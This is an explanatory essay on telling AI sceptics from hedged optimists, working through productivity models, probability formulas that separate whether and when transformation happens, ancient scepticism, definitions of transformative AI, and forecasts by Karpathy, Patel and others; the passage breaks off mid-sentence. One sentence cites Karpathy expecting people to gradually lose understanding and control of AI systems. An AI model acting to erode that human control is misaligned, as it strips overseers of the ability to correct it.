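# Scepticism and hedged optimism about AI: how to tell them apart

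## What does it mean to be sceptical about AI's effects?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do work that otherwise takes human intelligence, such as writing, programming or diagnosing illness. Nobody knows how much these systems will change society. Published estimates of AI's effect on productivity span orders of magnitude, as Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) note in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, and forecasts of its effect on employment range from negligible to catastrophic. People who doubt the larger forecasts are often called "AI sceptics", but their views differ. Some think AI is unlikely to transform society, while others expect it to and doubt only the predicted date or the kind of AI that will do it.

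Scepticism about AI's effects, in the narrow sense, is the view that AI is unlikely to bring about transformation before a stated date that is far enough off to matter. Transformation means change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Hedged optimism is the view that transformation is likely but its timing or form is uncertain. "Optimism" refers only to the size of the expected effects, and many people who expect very large effects are afraid of them.

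### Four questions behind one word

A person called a sceptic may be answering any of four questions: what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it, how much difference that use will make, and whether its effects will be good. The answer to one question does not determine the answers to the others.

Korinek and colleagues, whose paper comes from the research institute of the AI developer Anthropic, build part of this separation into an economic model. They treat the share of tasks that AI affects, how much firms use it on those tasks, and the productivity gain per task as separate numbers. Suppose, as a simplified example, that AI can help with half of all tasks, firms use it in a fifth of the cases where it could help, and each use cuts the cost of the task by a fifth. The saving is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 2 per cent of all costs. If firms used it in every possible case, the saving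 would be 10 per cent, even if the AI did not improve.

Ability does not settle the size of the change either, because work that AI cannot do holds back the rest. Boaz Barak, in *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, gives a simplified version of a model by the economist Ben Jones. Let ρ be the share of research tasks that only people can do, and let λ be the number of times more productive AI is than people on all the others. Overall productivity then rises by a factor of

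1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/λ).

If people must still do half the tasks, the factor stays below 2 however good the AI becomes. If they must do a tenth, it can approach 10. So two people who agree about how capable AI will be on the tasks it can do may still expect effects that differ fivefold, because they disagree about ρ.

Korinek and colleagues report that AI's effects on the labour market have been relatively muted in economy-wide data, although measured use has grown fast. They say this could mean either that the effects will stay small or that the economy is at the very beginning of a much larger change. Someone can therefore correctly point out that AI has not yet had much effect on employment and still expect either outcome.

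Some doubts that sound sceptical, such as doubts about AI companies' valuations, are compatible with expecting AI to be transformative. Barak notes that the price of running a model at a given level of ability has been falling tenfold or more a year. That may be bad for a company that sells access to models, but it is good for everybody who wants to use one. An investor could think AI shares are overpriced because they expect AI to become cheap and common.

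Similarly, a person can doubt current AI products and still expect rapid progress. METR, a research organisation, measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a person would need, and finds that this length doubles every few months. Barak is sure that models do worse on messy real work than on tidy test tasks, a loss he calls a "messiness tax". But he suspects that the loss may be a constant fraction, which would leave the rate of doubling unchanged. If models could handle only tasks a sixteenth as long in real work as in tests, and the length doubled every six months (the figure Barak assumes), real-world performance would lag the tests by four doublings, or two years. Someone who ignored the loss would greatly overestimate today's products, but their forecasts would be only two years early. If the loss grows with the length of the task, the lag grows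 too, and there is still little evidence from field experiments on whether this happens.

A person can deny that AI will do good and still expect it to change everything. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who mainly expects that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead". His view is pessimistic about AI but very far from sceptical about its effects.

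### Suspending judgement, denying knowledge, thinking it unlikely

The Greek word *skepsis* means inquiry, and the ancient philosophers whom historians call sceptics did not generally claim that things were improbable. In *Outlines of Skepticism* (translated by Benson Mates, 1996), the fullest surviving account of Pyrrhonism, Sextus Empiricus divides philosophers into three groups according to their search for the truth. Dogmatists think they have found it. The Academics, the sceptics of Plato's Academy, assert that nobody can find it, according to Sextus. Pyrrhonists, named after Pyrrho of Elis, are still searching for it.

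The Pyrrhonist suspends judgement, which takes more than having no opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014), following the scholar Jonathan Barnes, defines a person as sceptical about a proposition if they have considered whether it is true and believe neither it nor its negation. Considering it means weighing arguments on both sides and finding them equally convincing. By this definition, someone who has never thought about the proposition "AI will transform society by 2050" is not sceptical about it, and neither is a critic who has refuted a single forecast of explosive growth and looked no further.

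An Academic sceptic, as Sextus describes the school, would say that nobody can know whether AI will transform society. Scholars dispute whether the Academics held such a doctrine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Greek Skepticism*, Arcesilaus, who turned the Academy to scepticism, refused to claim to know even that nothing could be known. On one interpretation, he only used his opponents' premises to show that their own theory of knowledge failed. Carneades, who led the Academy about a century later, allowed people to act on what they found convincing, but asked them to examine it more closely when more was at stake.

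The modern use, "thinks it unlikely", differs from both. A person who gives transformation a 5 per cent chance by 2050 has taken a side rather than suspended judgement, and they need not deny that anyone can know about the matter. Sextus would probably have put them among the Dogmatists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Skepticism* (2010) explains that a dogmatist, in the ancient usage, is anyone who puts forward and defends a positive answer, and they may do so with an open mind.

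The difference matters because people shift from one sense to another. "No one can predict this" is an Academic remark, and it counts against a confident "no" as much as against a confident "yes". Someone can believe it and still take transformation seriously. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that the only defensible position on the timing of such AI was very high uncertainty. He still put the chance of it within twenty years at 10 per cent or more, and thought that high enough to make AI risk a priority for his organisation, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

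### How much change is radical?

Sceptics need to say what they think is unlikely, and it is usually "transformative AI", a term Karnofsky defined in the same essay. His rough definition is AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He chose these two events because he thought they were the most significant in history, with permanent effects on the nature of civilisation.

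Since that leaves much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed version with three alternatives, any one of which suffices:

- AI could do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that goes on to drive a transition of this size.
- AI could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of its wages.
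- A technology that is itself a form of AI, e.g. surveillance or autonomous weapons, could become the main driver of such a transition.

Neither version requires AI to resemble a human mind. This separates transformative AI from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Karnofsky takes to mean a machine able to perform any intellectual task a human can. An AI that was excellent at designing experiments but poor at most other things might transform the world without being AGI. People less often discuss the opposite case, in which AGI does not transform the world. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, allow that some people may doubt whether even human-level AI would by itself change the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

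In Karnofsky's detailed definition of transformative AI, the alternative about jobs and wages concerns what AI *could* do, whereas his rough definition concerns what actually happens. Karnofsky says that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thinks anything that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one. Someone who expects very capable AI but very slow adoption would disagree that this is likely. They would believe in transformative AI on the detailed definition but might count as a sceptic on the rough one.

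Readers also tend to think Karnofsky meant a much smaller change than he did. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser reports that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" sounds similar. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and power over recorded history. They changed much more after the first industrial revolution than they did from the Black Death, the two world wars, or the "second and third industrial revolutions" implied by the popular phrase.

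Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone deal with the ambiguity by distinguishing levels of change. All the levels involve change that is practically irreversible, meaning that no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. The changes differ in breadth (how many parts of life they reach) and in extremity (how large they are for their time). Nuclear weapons permanently changed warfare but had narrow effects, while electricity affected nearly every part of life.

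| Level | What it takes | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible change, mainly in one domain | Nuclear weapons and warfare |
| Transformative | Practically irreversible change in most important aspects of life, typically with a general rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | All of that, and extreme enough to change the measures of human progress radically or to reverse trends thought irreversible | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

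The middle level is a general-purpose technology. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, following Lipsey and colleagues, define this as a technology that starts with much room for improvement and ends up in wide use, with many applications and spillover effects. Steam power, electricity, computers and the internet all qualify. The productivity gains often come late, after people have made many complementary inventions, so a technology with weak early effects may still be general-purpose.

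Karnofsky's "transformative" thus corresponds to Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's "radically transformative", and their plain "transformative" is a step below his. Two people could both say "I think AI will be transformative" and never discover that they disagree, because one means change on the scale of electricity and the other means change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Some later writers also use "radically transformative". *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), for instance, uses it for the most advanced AI in a strategy game, which it compares to the steam engine and farming. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone are more cautious about such comparisons. They see no consensus that any single technology produced change on this scale, and think clusters of technologies may have been needed.

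Other definitions draw the line elsewhere. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, defined the term as AI that transforms society by replacing humans in at least half of economically useful work. Economists have tended to define it by a growth rate. In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal define it, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports, as AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity to at least 3 to 5 times its historical average. (Total factor productivity is the part of output that the quantity of labour and capital does not explain.) When the same three economists convened a conference on the subject in September 2025, they used "transformative" to describe what the AI can do rather than the size of its effects. According to their introduction to the conference volume, they asked contributors to assume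 that AI at the level of a "country of geniuses in a data center" existed, and to work out the consequences.

### Growth as a measure

Growth rates are useful because people can compare them, and small differences in them compound. If output grows at a yearly rate *g*, after ten years it is (1 + *g*)¹⁰ times what it was.

| Growth per year | Output after ten years (today = 1) | Time to double | A comparison |
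|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 | 35 years | US growth per head over about 150 years (Barak) |
| 3.5% | 1.4 | 20 years | The gain from automating all cognitive work within a decade (Barak) |
| 10% | 2.6 | 7 years | Five times the US trend |
| 30% | 13.8 | under 3 years | Aschenbrenner's forecast for the end of the 2020s |

Barak calculates the 3.5 per cent from the share of the economy that AI could automate. If an industry makes up a fraction *x* of the economy, automating it completely can raise output by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *x*). Automating software, which is about 2 per cent of the economy, would therefore raise output by at most about 2 per cent. If cognitive work is 30 per cent of the economy, the limit is a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.4, which is 3.5 per cent a year if it happens over ten years. Adding this to ordinary growth of 2 per cent would give about 5.5 per cent a year,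 and Barak expects more if AI also speeds up discoveries in the industries it does not automate.

The 30 per cent forecast comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* lists it alongside much lower ones. At the low end, according to Barak, the economist Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.1 per cent a year. Korinek and colleagues cover much of the range with three scenarios for the United States in 2030, but don't assign them probabilities. Output is 1.6 per cent higher than it would be without AI under modest change, 8.3 per cent higher under substantial change, and 32 per cent higher under extreme change. In the extreme scenario, the only one whose effects they call transformative, growth reaches 15 per cent a year by 2030. They stop at 2030 largely because they leave out rapid advances in robotics.

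The rate of economic growth is an imperfect test of transformation, partly because a huge total gain can arrive slowly. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, points out that even if AI eventually multiplied world output tenfold, the increase could take so long that growth was never explosive. A tenfold rise works out at 2.3 per cent a year over a century, compared with 26 per cent a year over a decade.

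The industrial revolution would fail a test based on today's growth rates. According to a passage quoted at the head of Barak's essay, income per head in the West first began to grow at about 0.75 per cent a year. That was unprecedented after millennia of near stagnation, but at that rate income rises by 8 per cent in a decade and doubles in a little under a century. "As big as the industrial revolution" may therefore mean either an equally large eventual change in how people live or an equally sharp break with the previous rate of growth, which are different forecasts. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024), from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, narrows the meaning by adding to Karnofsky's definition that the transition happens over a much shorter time.

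Agrawal and colleagues summarise work by Coyle and Poquiz, who argue that gross domestic product (GDP) systematically misses effects of AI such as free digital goods and better personalised services. Barak accepts that GDP will not capture many of AI's effects, but he thinks it would show a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. This seems right for changes that make people richer, but it does not hold for Yudkowsky's scenario, in which growth stays at a steady 5 per cent until the last day.

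Suppose somebody says that AI will be as big as the internet. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone list the internet as a general-purpose technology, so on their scale this person expects AI to be transformative. That is a bold claim to anyone who thinks AI is a passing fashion. On Karnofsky's scale, however, an effect of that size falls well short of transformative, and if the person also thinks anything larger is unlikely, they are a sceptic about transformation. The growth figures support Karnofsky's classification. US income per head grew at roughly 2 per cent a year both before and after electrification, computers and the internet, which suggests that if AI has a similar effect, output per head will be 1.2 times as large in ten years. That would continue the past trend, though sustaining it might be a significant achievement, since growth could have slowed without those inventions.

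The same ambiguity affects descriptions of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compare AI with electricity, and any survey that asks people how large AI's impact will be. Calling a forecaster a sceptic without naming the level of impact doesn't tell readers whether the forecaster doubts that AI will matter as much as the industrial revolution or as much as the internet.

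## What separates doubting a change from doubting its date?

"I doubt that AI will do that" can mean either "not soon" or "not ever", so two people who agree on the size of a change may still misunderstand each other. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked other researchers when they expected superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people. Of those who replied, 67.5 per cent chose "more than 25 years". Etzioni described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts thought AI was a threat to humanity.

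Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that Etzioni had asked only about a date. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" and still considered the risk serious. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book Etzioni was criticising, also considered the risk serious, although he thought expert surveys gave too little probability to late dates. Dafoe and Russell added that the same answers would have supported the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable".

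### Whether and when

The confusion disappears if each person gives two numbers instead of one. Let *p* be the chance that transformation ever happens, and let G(*t*) be the chance that it has happened by date *t*, if it happens at all. The chance of transformation by date *t* is then

F(*t*) = *p* × G(*t*).

Someone who doubts the date thinks G will stay low for a long time. Someone who doubts the change itself thinks *p* is low. A forecast for a single date cannot show which of these a person believes, as two imaginary forecasters illustrate:

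| | *p* | G(2035) | Chance by 2035 | G(2100) | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.95 | 0.10 | 9.5% | 0.95 | 90% |
| Ben | 0.12 | 0.80 | 9.6% | 1 | 12% |

Anna and Ben would both put the chance of transformation by 2035 at about 10 per cent. But Anna is nearly certain that it is coming and expects it to take a while, whereas Ben thinks it probably won't happen, so only Ben is a sceptic. His numbers may look odd, but he might believe that today's enormous investment in AI is the only serious attempt anyone will make, and that if it hasn't brought transformation by the late 2030s, nothing will.

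Asking about a second, much later date separates the two kinds of doubt. Anna's probability rises more than ninefold between 2035 and 2100, while Ben's rises by a quarter. Some surveys collect both parts of the formula. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, a median date of 2050. The chance by 2050 is therefore about half of 80 per cent, or 40 per cent.

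Medical statisticians use the same formula for illnesses that treatment cures in some patients and only holds back in others. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance that a patient's illness has returned by time *t* as *p* × F₀(*t*), where *p* is the share of patients who are not cured. A patient who is well after a year may be cured or may relapse later. The data can't distinguish the two cases until the study has run long enough for practically all uncured patients to relapse.

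In the tutorial's example, a leukaemia trial, relapses, deaths and treatment failures continued to the end of the first year, so the first year's data gave no sign of a cured group. Over seven years the curve flattened, and the last year or more passed without further events. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) warns that researchers who judge by eye whether a study has run long enough may overestimate how many patients are cured.

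Economic data so far show little effect from AI, which is likewise consistent with both a late change and one that never comes. Doctors can compare many patients, but AI has only one history, so nobody can estimate *p* by counting cases. Any estimate has to rest on arguments about what AI will be able to do and what would follow.

### What a quiet decade would show

Suppose AI has not transformed society by 2035. Anna and Ben had both given this outcome a probability of about 90 per cent, so it does not show which of them was right. But it should change both their beliefs, by very different amounts.

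Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, use the example of a lost letter to show that the chance of finding something in the next place can rise while the chance of finding it at all falls. There is an 80 per cent chance that the letter is in a desk with eight drawers, and if so, it is equally likely to be in any of them. After four empty drawers, the chance that it is in the desk has fallen to 67 per cent, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10 to 17 per cent. After seven, both chances are 33 per cent.

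In the notation used for AI, the chance that transformation will ever happen, given that it has not happened by date *t*, is

*p* × (1 − G(*t*)) / (1 − *p* × G(*t*)).

Suppose transformation has not come by 2035. Anna, who doubts the timing, lowers her probability that it will ever come from 95 to 94 per cent, because she had thought it would probably come after that date. Ben, the sceptic, lowers his from 12 per cent to under 3 per cent, because he had thought that if it came at all, it would probably come by then.

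*Hope Function*, a short note on the work of Falk and colleagues, applies the search problem to checking every year whether anyone has created AI. Its author thinks this answers people who scoff at old technological forecasts that have not come true. But the answer works only for forecasters who had spread their probability over a long period, as Anna did. Someone who had been confident of transformation by 2035 would have to explain why it had not come by then.

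The calculation also shows a weakness of timing doubt. Falk and colleagues discuss a story in which Sherlock Holmes is certain that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl. If he really is certain, each empty bust he breaks leaves him just as certain and raises his hopes for the next one. Likewise, someone who sets *p* at exactly 1 can explain every quiet decade as a delay, so no amount of waiting will lower their confidence that the change is coming.

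### Doubting the ability and doubting the effect

Let *c* be the chance that AI ever reaches some stated capability, such as doing nearly all the work people do, and *e* the chance that transformation follows if it does. Then *p* = *c* × *e*, so *p* can be low because *c* is low or because *e* is low.

Suppose Carol is 90 per cent sure that AI will reach the capability but gives only a 10 per cent chance that it would then transform society. Dan gives the capability a 10 per cent chance but is 90 per cent sure that it would transform society. Both therefore put the overall chance of transformation at 9 per cent, so both are sceptics, but for opposite reasons. If a company demonstrated an AI with the capability, Carol's probability would rise to 10 per cent and Dan's to 90.

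Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, designed a survey that separates doubt about a change from doubt about its date. They asked economists and other groups how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress was by 2030, and what would happen to the economy in each case. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, yet the economists still forecast US growth of only 3.5 per cent a year by 2050. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu, by contrast, give roughly even odds that AI able to substitute broadly for human labour would bring explosive growth by 2100.

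Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they disagreed about the effects of highly capable AI, and less because of how fast they expected AI to improve. If this is right, better AI models will not settle most of the dispute. They could convince Dan, but Carol will want to see what happens in the economy.

The product *c* × *e* is a simplification, because weaker AI might also transform society. Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI allows for this by mentioning surveillance and autonomous weapons. If Dan gives transformation a 5 per cent chance even without the capability he has in mind, he should add 0.9 × 0.05 to his total, bringing it to 13.5 per cent.

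Dividing *p* into many steps can also make the estimate too low. Ten steps with an 80 per cent chance each multiply to 11 per cent, so someone can reach a very low number without feeling pessimistic about any single step. The multiplication is valid if each figure is the chance of that step *given* that all the earlier ones have succeeded. But people easily forget this condition, and if the first nine steps went well, the tenth is probably easier too.

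In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reached their estimate by multiplying the probabilities of a series of such steps. A commenter suspected that some of the steps overlapped, so that the same doubt lowered the result twice. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 60 per cent chance that researchers would develop the necessary algorithms in time, apparently after allowing for the many ways in which complicated projects go wrong. Later steps then seemed to lower the estimate again for the possibility that the algorithms would not work in a realistic amount of time.

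Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of less than 1 per cent, even if right, does not make them sceptics about AI in general. They set the bar for "transformative AGI" far above AGI itself, expect "stunning advancements" by 2043, and give substantially higher probabilities for later dates. Their estimate is a value of F(2043), and we can infer little about *p* from it.

### Karnofsky's conservatives and sceptics

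Karnofsky, in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* (2021), drew a similar distinction for a much larger event, the spread of humanity or its digital descendants through the galaxy. He thinks AI may set off an explosion of productivity this century and make this expansion possible soon afterwards. He contrasts his view with two others. The "conservative" view is that the expansion will happen but will take something like 500 years, or even 100,000, during which civilisations collapse and others replace them. The "skeptical" view is that it will never happen.

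Karnofsky calls the conservative's view, the sceptic's view and his own all "wild". On a chart of the galaxy's whole history, 100,000 years is less than a pixel wide, so even the conservative thinks that people alive today belong to a tiny group living just before the galaxy fills up. The sceptic can avoid that conclusion only by being very confident about something else, such as the limits of technology, the choices people will make in the distant future, or the certainty of human extinction.

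Karnofsky takes seriously the reasons galactic expansion might never happen. Settling other planets may be impossible, people may not want to do it, or they may destroy themselves first. He gives these possibilities a combined probability of more than 50 per cent, though he would find it strange to call them overwhelmingly likely. His own *p* for galactic expansion is therefore below one half. If "sceptic" meant anyone who thinks an event less likely than not, Karnofsky would be a sceptic about an event he asks readers to take seriously. The view he calls skeptical puts *p* close to zero, and *p* can be well above that while still being below one half.

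In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky makes a related argument about economic growth. He finds it almost impossible to imagine growth continuing at the present rate for more than about another 8,200 years. At 2 per cent a year, output would by then be more than 10⁷⁰ times what it is now. So growth must slow at some point. If it is already slowing for good, people today are living at the end of the fastest growth there will ever be, which is also a remarkable claim.

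These arguments remove one objection to radical forecasts. If every consistent view implies something astonishing, people cannot reject one just for being astonishing. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* applies this point to AI and argues that calling a modest forecast "conservative" conflates "sounds normal" with "robust to uncertainty". That is a fair reply to someone who dismisses transformation because it sounds like science fiction, but it does not answer someone like Carol, who has a specific reason to expect small effects. It also doesn't show that the astonishing views are equally likely.

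Applying Karnofsky's contrast to AI requires several adjustments. One is to replace galactic expansion with a change as large as the industrial revolution, since a person could think galactic expansion impossible and still expect AI to transform life on Earth.

The timescale also has to be shorter. A delay of 500 years would not show on a chart of the galaxy's history, but it is longer than the time since Isaac Newton. For anyone deciding what to study or which laws to pass, transformation in 500 years is much the same as no transformation. Karnofsky's "conservative" therefore doubts the timing of change in the galaxy, but someone who expected AI's transformation to take the same 500 years would, for most purposes, be a sceptic about this century.

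The reasons for "never" change too. Doubts about what AI can do, or how much difference it would make, replace doubts about starships and alien civilisations. Extinction remains a reason only if something other than AI, such as a nuclear war, causes it.

Finally, the charge of wildness has less force against a sceptic who gives a date. It takes great confidence to say that humanity will never do something in all the time it has left, and much less to say that AI will not transform society by 2100.

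Karnofsky says in the interview that if AI automated science, progress that would otherwise take 100,000 years might take ten years, or one. Someone who expects such AI soon but thinks galactic expansion is 100,000 years away therefore needs to explain what would delay it.

### Why the label needs a date

The obvious objection to any line between sceptics and believers is that it moves with the horizon. Over the next three years almost everyone is a sceptic about transformation. Over an unlimited future almost everyone is a believer, since few people are prepared to say "never". The effect is easy to see for someone who thinks that the chance of transformation is the same every year:

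| Chance each year | Within 3 years | By 2100 (74 years) | Within 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 52% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 7% | 39% |

The person in the top row doubts that transformation will come in the next three years, is undecided about this century, and is practically certain that it will come within the next five centuries. If the yearly chance stays constant, however small, the event will eventually happen. Someone who thinks transformation may never come must therefore believe that the yearly chance will eventually fall towards zero, either because some obstacle is permanent or because civilisation will not last.

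The objection is correct, and the remedy is to name a date whenever one uses the word. The date should be late enough that most people who expect transformation at all expect it by then. Medical statisticians have a similar rule. They can't realistically wait until no patient could possibly relapse, so *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* proposes stopping when the chance of a later relapse falls below a small threshold.

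By this standard, 2100 works well for Anna, who thinks that transformation, if it comes, has only a 5 per cent chance of coming later. The date also matters to people now, because many of today's children will live to see it. It works badly for someone who expects transformation in 500 years, who is best described in full, as a sceptic about this century who expects the change eventually.

### Six questions to ask

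These considerations lead to six criteria.

| Question | A sceptic's typical answer | A hedged optimist's typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| How large a change do you mean? | One like the industrial revolution, which I doubt | One like the industrial revolution, which I expect |
| By what date? | Unlikely even by 2100 | Perhaps not by 2035, but probably by 2100 |
| How likely is it ever to happen? | Unlikely | Likely |
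| Will the obstacle last? | Yes, or at least for longer than matters | No, it only delays the change |
| What happens if the capability arrives? | Not much, or "it won't arrive" | Radical change, perhaps after a delay |
| What would change your mind? | AI doing what I said it couldn't, or a sharp rise in growth | A lasting halt in progress, or capable AI that changes little for decades |

The size of the change a person expects, the date they expect it by and the probability they give it together determine which label fits. People usually give no numbers, and then the other questions help. Someone who has considered the matter and declines to say whether transformation is likely is an agnostic. Each question can mislead if asked alone.

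The same people can look like believers or doubters depending on how large a change they are asked about. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how AI would rank among technologies by 2040. On average, experts gave a 70 per cent chance that it would matter at least as much as electricity, but only a 35 per cent chance that it would reach the level of agriculture or beyond. A journalist could truthfully report either number as the experts' view of whether AI will be "transformative".

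Asking whether a change will happen by a particular year can make similar forecasts look opposed. If one person's median date is 2045 and another's is 2055, they will give opposite answers about 2050, though their forecasts may be almost the same. If the year is very distant, such as 3000, people may answer without much thought because nobody now alive will have to answer for the forecast.

The eventual probability has the same problem, because it is easy to say "of course it will happen eventually". A person may say it to seem open-minded while reasoning about everything else as though it never will. Even a sincere answer can mislead. Someone with *p* = 0.95 and G(2100) = 0.05 gives transformation less than a 5 per cent chance by 2100, which is lower than Ben's.

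The obstacle a person names often shows whether they doubt the change itself or only its date. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey by Karger and colleagues, reports that some economists pointed out that electrification and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and that power plants and data centres take years to build. These obstacles are temporary. Other economists expected human labour to remain a bottleneck in some sectors, which might be permanent.

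But a temporary obstacle can outlast the horizon, and so can a series of short ones. Slow adoption may also keep growth too low to pass a test based on growth rates, however large the eventual gain. And a person can be wrong about which obstacles will last, so the criterion shows what they believe, not whether they are right.

Asking people what would happen if the capability arrived only works if they all imagine the same capability. One person may picture a better chatbot and another a replacement for every worker. Karger and colleagues therefore described their scenarios in detail. They told respondents that AI had to do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do, and that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people had adopted it. A single answer can still leave out a lot of doubt. The economists' forecast of 3.5 per cent growth a year came with an 80 per cent range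 from 1 to 7 per cent, so many of them were far from sure that the effects would be modest.

The evidence that people say would change their minds should match what they doubt. A demonstration that AI can do most jobs ought to change Dan's mind and barely affect Carol's, so if Carol says it would persuade her, her real doubt may be about the capability. People can also name evidence that could not arrive before the horizon, or explain away the evidence they named when it does arrive. Willingness to revise a view is also easy to misread. After a quiet decade, Ben would cut his probability by more than three-quarters while Anna would hardly change hers. Anna might look stubborn, but both would have updated correctly from where they started.

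## Which doubts about AI still imply radical change?

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, said that AGI was about a decade away. Fortune (2025) called his view a "sobering assessment" of the industry's progress. But Karpathy wrote on X soon afterwards that ten years should count as a very bullish forecast, and that it seemed gloomy only compared with the hype.

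Karpathy made his forecast in the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He was objecting to people who called 2025 the year of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, as an employee or intern would. He said agents were not intelligent enough, could not use a computer properly, and did not remember what people told them. He thought these problems were "tractable" but difficult, and estimated ten years by averaging over his experience of other people's predictions, which covered about 15 years.

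Much of that experience came from Tesla, where Karpathy describes progress as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90 per cent of the time has one nine, one that works 99 per cent of the time has two, and one that works 99.9 per cent of the time has three. Each nine takes about the same work. In his five years at Tesla, the team gained two or three nines. At that pace, going from 90 per cent to 99.999 per cent would take seven to ten years. Karpathy thinks serious software is like driving in this respect, because one mistake can leak the personal data of millions of people.

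Such an obstacle delays a change without preventing it, so Karpathy's doubt was about timing. He also expects the result to be "extremely foreign". In the outcome he thinks most likely, people gradually lose understanding and control of the systems around them.

Karpathy soon changed his mind about agents. In January 2026 The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* reported that he thought they had crossed a threshold of coherence the month before. In February he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He joined Anthropic's pre-training team in May, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026), so his later remarks come from an employee of an AI developer. By October he was saying that most professionals still saw only a modest benefit while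 a small group experienced "the vertigo of the curve going vertical", as Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* reports.

None of these statements gives a new date for AGI. Karpathy had told Patel that programming was the perfect first task for language models, because it consists of text and programmers already have tools for displaying and checking changes. Slides, for example, have neither advantage. The models' success at programming should therefore shorten his ten-year estimate by less than it would if programming were a typical job.

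### A missing ability or the wrong route

Patel doubts that AGI is close because he thinks AI lacks continual learning. A new employee gets better over months of corrections and small failures, but a language model does not keep what it learns from one job for the next. According to a summary of *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), in June 2025 he gave even odds that AI would be able to prepare taxes from start to finish by 2028, and even odds that it would learn on the job as well as a person, for any white-collar work, by 2032.

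Patel, in the original essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast's site, rejects the claim that today's models would change the economy more than the internet did even if progress stopped. He thinks big companies have not rebuilt their work around AI because it is hard to get ordinary humanlike labour out of the models, rather than because of stodgy management. He therefore disagrees with people such as Narayanan and Kapoor, who mainly blame slow adoption.

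But if the missing ability arrives, Patel expects enormous effects. He told Karpathy that AI able to replace a person would be like adding 10 billion people to the planet, each of them able to invent things or start companies. Growth rose from about 0.2 to 2 per cent a year with the industrial revolution, and he expects another jump like that. He mentions growth of 20 per cent, at which output would double in under four years. He cites as precedents Hong Kong and Shenzhen, which grew by 10 per cent or more a year for decades. Both were catching up with richer places, so they show that an economy can absorb such fast growth, but not that the leading economies could generate it.

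Patel is therefore clearly a hedged optimist. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he added an argument about when AGI will arrive. AI companies were paying to have models practise particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. He still expected AGI within a decade or two.

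Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, goes further. He thinks language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, a view the French magazine Alliancy was still reporting in September 2026. His objection is to the route, and in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) he proposed a different one. A machine would learn how the world works, largely by observation, and plan by predicting the results of its actions. He left Meta to start a company that pursues this approach.

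Let *q* be the chance that language models lead to human-level AI, and *r* the chance that something else does if they don't. The chance of getting there by some route is

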